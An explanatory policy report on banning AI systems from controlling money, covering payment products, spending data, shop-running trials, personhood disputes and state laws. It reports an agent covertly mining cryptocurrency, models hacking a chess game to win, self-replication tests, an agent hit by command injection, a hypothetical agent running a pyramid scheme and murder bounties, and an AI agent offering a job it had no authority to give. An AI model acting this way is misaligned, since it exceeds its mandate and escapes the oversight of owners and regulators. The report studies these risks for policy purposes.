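# Banning AI systems from controlling money: legal power, scope, verification and enforcement

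## How an AI system can come to hold or control money

A proposed legal ban on AI systems controlling money would stop software from owning money or deciding where it goes. Some lawmakers and writers want such a ban, while others, including officials in Delaware and Argentina, propose companies that an AI system may run. The disagreement has become practical because AI agents, which plan and act through software tools without a person directing each step, can now make payments. They can buy data, book flights or trade cryptocurrency, and several large firms sell products that let them do this.

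"Having money" can mean several things, and a law has to specify which one it covers. **Title** is legal ownership of an asset. Only people and entities with legal personhood can have it. Legal personhood is the status that lets a company own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. **Custody** is practical possession of whatever moves the asset, such as an account login. A **mandate** is permission from an owner to move the owner's assets within stated limits. For example, an employee who pays a firm's bills has a mandate but no title, and a thief with a stolen password has custody without title or a mandate. **Control** is the power to decide whether, when and to whom an asset moves, and a party can have it without title.

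### One payment of $100, made three ways

Suppose an owner asks an agent to buy a $100 train ticket and gives it the details of a debit card. The agent fills in the seller's payment page. The seller's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment. The owner has title to the funds throughout, and the agent has a mandate for one ticket. The agent also has weak custody, since the card details are enough to start a payment, but the issuing bank keeps the account and can refuse. If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the owner can dispute the charge, but it is uncertain how well that will work. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges that the card industry wrote its dispute rules for purchases made at human speed, and that it is unclear who should answer for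 an agent's mistake.

A cryptocurrency is a digital asset whose balances are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each balance belongs to an address, and a secret number called a private key authorises transfers from that address. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and signs transfers with it. In a self-custody wallet, the user holds the key, with no bank or exchange in between. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Companies issue most stablecoins, and the most important one for agents is Circle's USDC.

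Now suppose the owner sends $100 in USDC to an address whose private key the agent holds. To pay, the agent writes a transfer and signs it. The network's computers check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, then record the payment without checking what the owner wanted. A court would probably say that the owner had title until the agent paid, and that the owner's instructions set the agent's mandate, but the network enforces neither the title nor the mandate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes owning a coin on the Bitcoin blockchain as simply being the recipient address in a correctly signed message.

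An AI agent that holds funds can spend far more than it was told to. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A card issuer might have declined or reversed such a payment, but a blockchain transfer is final.

A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules, can narrow the gap. An owner could use one to release no more than $100 a day to the agent, whatever the agent signs. But a smart contract can also widen the gap, because in most cases nobody, including its creator, can alter it once it is running. A badly designed one may go on paying out with no person able to stop it.

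In the third case, a company has title to $100 in a bank account that a human director opened. An AI system reads the invoices and decides which supplier gets the $100, and a clerk enters the payment. The system has no title and no login, and the written mandate may be in the clerk's name. But if the clerk always pays what the system proposes, the system decides where the money goes, and a rule about keys and passwords would not cover this arrangement.

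Mandates also differ in width. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the security of agents that handle money, set out four levels:

- At level 0 the agent only advises, and people take every action.
- At level 1 it executes types of transaction that a person has approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions.
- At level 2 it executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review the results from time to time.
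- At level 3 it manages a portfolio or a financial operation by itself, and people set only the goals and constraints.

The paper defines an autonomous financial agent as one that makes transactions without human approval for each. It groups blockchain wallets, stored-value accounts and delegated payment credentials together as "digital wallets". This grouping suits a study of security, because a hijacked agent can do damage with any of the three. It suits a statute less well, because a bank or wallet company can block the payment in some of these arrangements, while nobody can in others.

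AI agents can also get money without a deposit from an owner, by selling services to other agents or by trading. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet containing a novelty token and promoted the token until the holding was worth over $1 million. They also cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent under development had opened covert network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although no human had told it to.

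### Why a bank asks for a name and a wallet does not

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a check often called "know your customer" (KYC). Conventional money mostly sits with institutions that can monitor payments, stop them or freeze accounts. Governments have used these powers against money laundering and terrorist financing, but they work only if the bank knows whose account it is. Software has no passport or legal existence for a bank to verify, so an AI agent gets access to a bank account through a person or company that has passed the check.

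Nobody issues wallet addresses, so nobody checks who is getting one. A program on any computer can pick a very large random number as the private key and compute the address from it with a fixed formula. Most blockchains publicly show every address and amount, but they don't attach names. The network processes a transfer signed by an AI agent exactly as it would one signed by a person.

Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and so do firms that keep private keys on behalf of users. The stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can also freeze tokens at any address, and according to Allen and colleagues they do so when sanctions authorities ask. Marino and Juels list ways around these controls, including exchanges with lax checks and mixing services that hide where funds came from. Even so, identity checks remain an obstacle for software acting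 alone. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Black and colleagues of whether AI models could copy themselves onto outside servers. The models completed many of the steps, such as renting computers from cloud providers, but not the whole task, and they had particular difficulty with identity verification.

### The products that let agents pay

Most of the public evidence about agent payments concerns x402, a protocol that Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, launched in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but that went unused because there was no cheap way to pay. When an agent requests data from a website, the site returns code 402 with a price and a payment address. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain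 and covers the network fee, and the site then releases the data. The buyer needs no account with the seller, and no person approves the payment. Most of these purchases cost less than the fixed fee on a card payment.

In February 2026 Coinbase added a wallet product for agents. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* says that the owner can cap what an agent spends in a session and limit the size of each transaction, and that Coinbase screens payments for risk. The private keys stay in Coinbase's systems, where the agent never sees them. Coinbase's documentation explains that the agent logs in with a one-time code sent by email and can then hold and spend USDC. In legal terms, this product is close to the card case, because the agent has a login and a mandate, and a company can refuse its payments. Coinbase for Agents, which followed in June 2026, keeps to that pattern. The Defiant's *Coinbase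 Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay* describes how users connect an existing Coinbase account, set spending limits and give access to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which can then trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, also caps what an agent can spend from its wallets, at a limit set by the account's owner.

Other products give the agent the key itself. According to Mao and colleagues, OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, lets the AI model either control private keys directly or sign under delegated authority. An agent that holds its own key can transact on the network without going through a firm.

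Other schemes let agents pay by card. Visa lists the Trusted Agent Protocol, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce, which all extend existing card authorisation and fraud controls to purchases that an agent starts. Visa expects agents that shop for people at ordinary consumer prices to use cards, and programs that make tiny payments to each other to use stablecoins. Card and stablecoin schemes already overlap. Visa contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe built with Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments. Dune, a data company that sells through the protocol, reports that Visa supplied a specification for paying by card. The Machine Payments Protocol settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks from mid-March 2026. Visa's article has no usage figures for the card schemes.

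### How much agents actually spend

x402 payments settle on public blockchains, so outsiders can count them. Visa did so with the data firm Artemis. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is an academic count of the payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, which carries most of the traffic. Hodge (2026) published another count, *Who’s Actually Paying?*, for TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain transactions. The most recent totals come from Chainalysis, another tracing company, as reported in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

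| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, without identified wash and test activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | From May 2025, published 9 September 2026; Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| FintecDaily, from Chainalysis | To September 2026; Base, Solana and others | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |

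The totals differ, which is unsurprising because nothing on the blockchain marks a payment as x402 and each counter needs a rule for recognising one. Ling and colleagues counted only payments that went through known facilitators. If they had counted every transfer with the same technical signature, the value on Base would have been $772 million. All the counts describe very small payments. In the Chainalysis figures, 87% of payments are between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

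A large number of payments is also weak evidence of trade. Facilitators cover the network fees, so a seller can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues grouped addresses that had drawn funds from a common source and checked whether each payment left its group. They classed 21% of payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop, and another 64% as internal to a linked group. Internal payments are not necessarily fraudulent, since a company that funds many customers' wallets from one treasury leaves a similar trace. The value that might be independent trade was between $187,861, the amount they traced to services they could name, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be manufactured.

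Hodge tried to estimate how much of the spending came from agents rather than simple scheduled scripts, which leave the same record. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied a loose test, which counted payers whose payments were small and varied in price. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to buy from more than one seller. Of the remaining money, 0.6% passed the strict test and 7.5% passed the loose one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over some sixteen months. Hodge acknowledges that the true share could be higher, because an agent that keeps buying one service at one price would look like a script.

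On this evidence, a ban would now interrupt very little commerce on x402. But the counts don't cover agents that pay by card, trade through an exchange account or direct a company's funds, and the sums those agents handle could be far larger.

### What a wallet changes

Coinbase advertised its wallets as giving agents "the power of autonomy". Allen and colleagues dispute such claims by distinguishing two meanings of autonomy. An AI system has *intelligence autonomy* when it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following a fixed script. A program has *execution autonomy* when nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, because it doesn't make the agent more intelligent and whoever runs the servers can still switch them off. The agent gains only automation, the ability to pay without a person approving each transaction, and an ordinary bank or card company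 can provide that through a suitable software connection.

The argument holds for an agent on a server that an identifiable person rents. It is weaker where the agent's program runs on a decentralised network, and Marino and Juels point to a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis that lets developers deploy agents this way. Allen and colleagues list detecting and shutting down such agents as an unsolved research problem. A law aimed only at wallets would not cover the technology that removes an operator's power to stop the agent, because the wallet only removes the bank's power to stop a payment.

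No legal system is known to let software own money. An agent with a private key can spend the money at that address, but courts look for a person or company behind the agent and may find none. A ban that only stopped AI systems from owning money would therefore change little. The dispute is mostly about control, meaning what an AI system may do with someone else's money. An assistant with a $100 limit on its owner's card has some control, and so does a system that directs a company's whole treasury. Anyone drafting a ban has to decide whether to treat them alike.

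## Deciding what harm to prevent and whether a lesser rule would do

An AI assistant with a $100 spending limit and a system that directs a company's treasury need the same rule only if they could cause the same harm. Supporters of a ban want to prevent at least four harms, and each comes from a different kind of control over money.

### Four aims and the control each would forbid

One aim is to keep AI systems from gaining power that humans cannot take back. Money makes almost any goal easier to reach, because it buys computing power, services and human labour. A system that has learned a goal its developers did not intend may therefore seek money to help reach it, and Marino and Juels expect cryptocurrency to be a frequent target. For this aim, who legally owns the money matters much less than how much the system can accumulate and whether any person can stop it. The ban would have to cover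 an agent that holds the only copy of a private key, and a company whose directors cannot in practice overrule the AI system that runs it. It could exempt an agent that buys a train ticket with a debit card, because the bank can block the card.

A legislature might instead want a human to answer for losses, so that victims have someone to claim against if an agent pays the wrong person or breaks a contract. An AI system could then control any amount of money, provided that an identifiable person or company with enough assets was liable for its actions. The rule would forbid agents with no owner, companies with no human members, and owners who use a company without assets to avoid liability.

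Preventing fraud and theft requires different measures, because a human owner is no safeguard when the owner is the criminal. Criminals can use agents to run scams, and thieves can trick an agent into sending them its owner's money. The dangerous powers, even when the sums are small, are making unchecked, irreversible payments to strangers and selling tokens or smart contracts to the public.

The remaining aim is to protect markets. Automated trading programs amplified the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Many AI systems built on one model could also make the same trade at once. In an interview with The Economist, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said he expects AI systems to design financial instruments that almost nobody understands, so that governments might simply follow the software's advice in a crisis (Infobae, *Yuval Noah Harari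 advirtió que la IA será cada vez más capaz*, 2026). A ban meant to protect markets would cover mandates to trade fast or in large amounts. It would therefore apply to a bank's trading system even if the bank has title to every asset, keeps custody and accepts liability for every loss. A rule about wallets or missing owners would not cover that system.

### Trials in which a model ran a business

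Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of letting a model manage a small shop. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The model was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

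The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into giving them discount codes and free goods, and the shop's value fell most steeply when the model bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

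The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools that let the model see what the shop had paid for each item and check suppliers' prices in a web browser. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that required the model to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

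Anthropic also added a second agent to act as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. This is a reason for a statute not to accept one AI system's approval of another's payments as a safeguard.

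The agents also came close to breaking the law without any sign of intending to. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire a staff member as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

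Neither phase let a model pay an outside supplier by itself. In the first, its email tool could not send real emails, and in the second, Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a human would check each purchase. The trials are therefore evidence about how well models decide, but not much evidence about what happens when nobody can refuse the payment. The customers were mostly colleagues having fun, although Wall Street Journal reporters who later tested the system in their newsroom also found ways to get free goods. Because the results improved so much between phases, the loss figures are a poor guide to newer models. The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative, especially their readiness to agree with whoever was asking.

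In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' goods over Slack without consulting those employees before closing a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, using one to determine which goods were actually exchanged and keeping the other three for study. The experiment shows that agents can negotiate and conclude sales without human approval. It is weak evidence about fraud because everyone involved worked for the same company.

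### Tests, incidents and predicted harms

Researchers also test whether a model could obtain money by itself, usually when testing whether it could copy itself to rented servers and keep them running. Marino and Juels cite a 2023 evaluation that included setting up a Bitcoin wallet. No model completed RepliBench, a set of UK AI Security Institute tests by Black and colleagues. Such tests measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show that it would try unprompted. We can also infer little about later models from the failures of those tested in early 2025.

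Marino and Juels would go further and class access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, since an agent can easily exchange it for goods and services. This seems too broad, because an agent with $50 in cryptocurrency cannot rent much computing power. A rule based on their argument would also need a threshold.

Agents have lost money through both error, as with Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip, and theft. An agent named AIxbt lost $100,000 in the cryptocurrency ether to a command injection attack, in which an attacker gets an agent to treat the attacker's text as an instruction. The agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency unprompted is the closest of these cases to an AI system seeking resources for itself. It did not need to be given a bank account or a wallet, so a law addressed to banks and wallet companies would not have stopped it, though a duty on developers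 to monitor their agents might have.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because newspapers report an agent that loses a fortune and not the thousands that make payments correctly. None of these agents came close to holding power that humans could not take back.

Marino and Juels's argument is mostly about harms that have not yet occurred. They imagine an owner who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, and they describe three kinds of harm that could result.

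- *Autonomy* means that nobody can stop or undo what the agent has done. The contract can go on taking victims' money after the agent is switched off.
- *Anonymity* means that investigators may be unable to connect the scheme with the agent, or even to tell that an AI system is behind it.
- *Automaticity* means that a smart contract can guarantee payment to strangers, which makes it easier to recruit helpers. In their example the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a bounty for killing them.

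Marino and Juels base their argument on real properties of blockchains, but they concede, in a section on opposing views, that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and the public ledger all weaken those properties. A critic could also object that people already commit these crimes with blockchains. They reply that AI agents work at a scale people cannot match and may do harm that no human intended. That reply is persuasive for fraud, where cheap labour allows more attempts, but how much agents would add to the other harms is still unknown.

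Their remedies also stop short of a ban. They suggest testing agents before release, limiting how much an agent can hold and spend, building off-switches into smart contracts, and using wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's. They warn that an agent might deceive the human signer into approving payments without real scrutiny.

### The dispute over companies without humans

The public argument has been more about companies than wallets. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) traces it to 3 June 2026, when President Javier Milei of Argentina and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote in the Financial Times about a planned "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots would own and run it, and human shareholders would be optional. Harari replied in the same newspaper that governments must not grant AI agents legal personhood.

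Harari calls personhood a master key. According to Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari destacó a Milei como un político audaz* (2026), he accepts that AI-run companies might create enormous wealth, but he objects that personhood would also let them own assets, hire people, bring lawsuits and give money to political campaigns, with no human making the decisions or facing the consequences. In a statement read out in HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, Sapienship, the organisation that publishes his policy work, predicts that millions of AI agents would "control financial assets" and invest money without human supervision.

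This is a strong argument against giving AI systems legal title, but it does not cover every kind of control. A law that did exactly what Harari asks would still let an AI system hold a private key or direct the payments of a human-owned company.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes a fuller case for prohibition. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. They separate "natural" personhood, which humans have because of what they are, from "juristic" personhood, which the law gives to companies for convenience. They argue that present AI systems do not qualify for the natural kind because, even if they were conscious, their consciousness would lack the endurance and unity that make someone a person. They reject the juristic kind because of the rights that would follow. In *Here on the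 threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) explains that companies have acquired many person-like rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, that an AI system running a company would inherit them all at once, and that some AI systems would then use those rights to argue for more.

The inheritance argument is the stronger of the two steps. A legislature could try to create AI-run companies with fewer rights, but US courts have recognised some corporate rights as constitutional, and a state such as Delaware, which is exploring companies run by an AI agent, could not remove those by statute. The second step, that limited rights would grow into full personhood, is a political forecast. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which also includes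 the vote. Companies have existed for over four centuries and still cannot vote. Hoel and Aguirre can answer that no company could argue for its own rights in conversation with millions of people, and the comparison with companies does not settle whether that would matter.

The paper's recommendations are narrower than its title. It recommends control of AI systems by natural persons, a register of those systems, and records of decisions that a court can read. Under those rules, an AI agent could still make payments if a human could overrule it. Public opinion appears to favour that position. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters that Brakel cited, 77% said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, while 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

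### Whether penalties would work on an AI system

Harari argues that an AI-run company would be hard to deter because a human chief executive fears ten years in prison more than bankruptcy, and an AI system has no body to imprison. He also cites a Palisade Research study in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, playing against a powerful chess program, often cheated by hacking the game when about to lose. The study supports his claim that models may break rules to reach a goal, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a fine.

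Milei answered on 18 June in the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He notes that Harari equates bankruptcy with death for an AI-run company and predicts that such a company would do anything to avoid it. If so, Milei argues, the company has more to lose than a human executive, so it should keep strictly within the law. He adds that humans also exploit loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

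Milei identifies a real tension, but his conclusion holds only while the company is solvent. A firm that is about to fail has already lost everything a fine could take, so it has nothing more to lose from a reckless or illegal gamble. Prison still deters a human manager at that point. The threat of bankruptcy also fails to deter if someone can restart the same AI system in a new company the next day.

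The first phase of Project Vend provides a little direct evidence. The model's instructions said that a negative balance meant bankruptcy, but it kept selling at a loss and gave its stock away because customers asked. Harari and Milei both assume a system that works hard to survive, and this model did not behave that way, although one old model in a staff shop cannot settle the question.

### Property as a reason to cooperate

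Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, start from the same danger as many supporters of a ban but reach the opposite conclusion. They propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring basic claims for wrongs done to them. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most or all tasks.

They argue that if an AI system has goals that conflict with human goals, people will want to switch it off, and the system can reach its goals only by stopping them from doing so. Each side then has a reason to strike first. Threatening to punish the system would not deter it, because it already expects the worst that humans can do to it. A legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it.

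Suppose each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack, and that a side attacking alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore attack and get 1 point each instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that trade adds 2 to each side's result when both hold back. Peace is then worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from attacking a peaceful opponent, so neither side gains by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein argue that many small exchanges could have this effect. For example, humans might trade computing power for a cure for a disease. The AI system would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue so that nobody could extort its services. Once it had wealth, fines would also start to deter it, because it would have something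 to lose.

Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because holding back is still a mistake against an opponent who attacks, yielding 0 instead of 1. Peace also requires the gains from trade to be larger than the gains from attacking. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the stronger side's time is worth more elsewhere. This principle implies that some trade would be profitable for an AI system, but not that trading with humans would be more profitable than taking their resources.

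They acknowledge that rights might let AI systems enrich themselves and then push humans aside, but consider this less likely than it seems. Anyone who thinks it likely will see a ban on AI systems holding title as the safer choice. Even someone who accepts their theory could support a ban for now, because the theory concerns systems that pursue their own goals over long periods, and the Project Vend agents did not behave that way. An agent with a private key also lacks the proposed protection, since it cannot enforce a contract in court.

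### Legal form, limited liability and split companies

Milei defends AI-run companies mainly on the ground that they protect victims, since a company has its own net worth and anyone it harms knows which assets to claim. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he argues, identifying those assets matters more, and he would rather have a company to sue than no protection at all. He also notes that the law can dissolve a company or seize its property. No country had a comprehensive legal framework for fully autonomous companies at the time of the dispute, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, so neither side could point to results.

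Registration would help only when somebody registers. It would not make it easier to find an agent that earns cryptocurrency at an unregistered address, and the agent's operator would have little reason to come forward. A register would also identify the company but not the AI system that controls it or the blockchain addresses it uses, unless the law required those details too.

Even a registered company may have too little money to pay its victims. Brakel warns that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and allow it to fail. The usual remedy is to make each company hold a minimum amount of capital. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains that this may not work because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for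 AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose an owner has $1 million and runs 100 agents, any of which might cause a $1 million loss. If one company holds the money and runs all the agents, a victim can claim the full $1 million. If the owner splits the money and agents equally among 100 companies, each company meets a $10,000 capital requirement, but the victim can claim only $10,000 and the owner keeps the rest. A much higher minimum would prevent the split, but it would also exclude the small new firms that Milei expects AI to make possible.

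Zucca also points out that many entities may run on one model, so a single defect could harm all their customers at once. Insurance works well only when losses mostly occur separately. A capital rule can also miss this risk. Some regulatory systems require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes, and a firm that meets this standard gains almost nothing by preventing a disaster in that 0.5%.

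He proposes combining the liabilities of all entities under common control, and requiring model developers to pay for harm caused by defects and hold capital for that purpose. This would allow AI-run companies to exist, so he is arguing for conditions rather than a ban. But his proposal weakens Milei's case considerably, because the liability of the people and developers behind the company would protect victims, and the company's legal form would add little protection. It is also unclear what "common control" would mean for a group of companies with no human shareholders.

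### A ban compared with a limit, a licence and strict liability

Each aim has a rule that suits it better than the others do.

| Rule | Aim it serves best | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on AI control of money | Preventing power that humans cannot take back | Agents that hold their own keys can pay regardless | Stops ordinary purchases and automated company payments |
| Spending limit | Reducing losses from error, fraud and theft | Many copies of an agent multiply the limit | Low, since wallet companies already offer limits |
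| Licence | Protecting markets | People running their own agents may not apply | Testing, delay and an advantage for large firms |
| Strict liability of the owner | Keeping a human answerable | Owners may be missing, poor or hidden behind split companies | Insurance, and less use of agents by small firms |

A spending limit gives the most protection for the least money. A working limit of $1,000 a day would have capped Lobstar Wilde's loss at $1,000 on the day of its mistake, and the same is true of AIxbt. The limit has to apply to the owner, not to each agent, because someone running 1,000 copies with $100 a day each could spend $100,000 a day. An agent that earns money, as Terminal of Truths did, could still build up a large balance while staying within its spending limit, so a law meant to limit the power of AI systems would need to cap the balance as well.

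Under strict liability, the owner pays for any loss the agent causes, even if the owner was careful. Owners would then have a reason to set sensible limits themselves, and the state would not have to choose a figure for every use. The rule depends on finding an owner with money, so it needs Zucca's proposals on split companies and developers. Compensation also does not help when humans can't reverse the harm.

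A licence suits large trading systems, because a regulator could test them and check how many firms rely on the same model. The tests would need to include people who persistently try to cheat the system, because one that works with cooperative users may still fail against a thief. In Anthropic's Project Vend trials, employees gradually lost interest in tricking the AI shopkeeper, and the company had to bring in outsiders to keep trying.

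A full ban would cover all four aims in theory, but it would mainly burden people who use the products that firms can control. Banks and wallet companies would have to refuse agents whose payments they can now cap and block. Owners who still wanted an agent that pays could give it the private key to a self-custody wallet, where no firm can cap or block payments. A ban could therefore leave the public worse off on fraud and answerability than a limit combined with strict liability.

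The case for prohibition is strongest for power that humans cannot take back, because limits and liability do not fully address that danger. A law could address it without a full ban by forbidding anyone to give an AI system control that no human can revoke, whether through a private key that only the system holds or through a company in which no human can overrule it. No AI system in the trials and incidents described so far kept money that its owner tried to recover, so the evidence for this danger is weaker than the evidence for error and theft. Supporters can reply that it would be too late to legislate after the first serious case. The narrower ban would also impose little burden, since card assistants and wallets like Coinbase's would remain legal. It would mostly affect people who give an agent sole custody of its keys or put it on a network where nobody can switch it off.

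## Finding the legal power to impose the ban

Most of the constitutional difficulty in a ban comes from its rules on control. A law against giving an AI system control that no human can revoke would restrict what people may do with their own money. Merely denying software the status of an owner would not restrict them in this way, because people who use agents keep title to their money. If a statute forbids people to let software decide when to pay, an owner who uses an agent has to cancel the arrangement, and the company that provides the wallet loses a customer. Either could sue, claiming that the law interferes with their property or their contract.

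A company is a legal person even when an AI system runs it, so a law that stripped it of its assets would take property from an owner that the US Constitution protects. A legislature has much more freedom before such companies exist, because nobody has a right to a legal form that the state has not created. That period may be short in Delaware. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that lawmakers there could consider a draft law on AI-run companies in January. Under the draft, the companies could own assets but could not carry on the business of banking.

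### State laws that deny personhood

US states have mostly taken the easier route of denying AI systems personhood. Idaho did so first, in 2022, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) shows how a short clause can go wrong. The first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which might have included human beings and corporations. Within a week the sponsor introduced a version that covered only nonhuman animals and protected companies. The final text, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to AI and preserves the status of any entity that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. It is unclear whether that clause would protect a type of company that the state recognised later.

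Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids public bodies, including courts, to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. Title to property is a legal right, so an AI system cannot hold it in Utah. But a Utah resident may still give an AI agent a private key, which would let it control cryptocurrency without title.

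Two other states only changed their definition of "person". North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes AI from the term in the state's laws. Tennessee did the same in April 2026, and its definition also excludes algorithms, software and machines of any type, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Under these definitions, a rule that "no person may" make certain payments would not bind the software, so the rule has to name the human or company behind the software.

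AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills on AI personhood in 12 states since 2022 and treats all four enacted laws as bans. It predicts that the laws will have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no legal rights. The main change is that judges can no longer recognise AI personhood through the common law, which courts develop case by case.

In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, challenged even this modest step, arguing that Utah's law was vague and unconstitutional on its face. Its main objection, explained in Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), was that the legislature had taken away the courts' power to interpret the law. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had no injury of their own that would let them sue, and could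 not show that the whole law was invalid. Liebman reports that the trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 on justiciability grounds, without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The case is little obstacle to a state that wants to deny title to AI systems.

Newer bills deal with property directly. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding decision-making roles in companies, according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would not recognize an AI system as an "owner, controller, or holder of title" of any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. This clause denies the software the legal status of "controller", but it does not forbid a person from letting the software make payments.

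Another part of the Missouri bill comes closer to regulating mandates. It would require owners to oversee and control any AI system that could reasonably be expected to affect property, and failure to supervise it might count as negligence. The bill would also attribute assets associated with an AI system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Those could be three different companies, none of them the customer who owns the money. A court that gave the customer's money to the developer would be taking property from its owner, so a drafter should attribute assets to the existing owner first.

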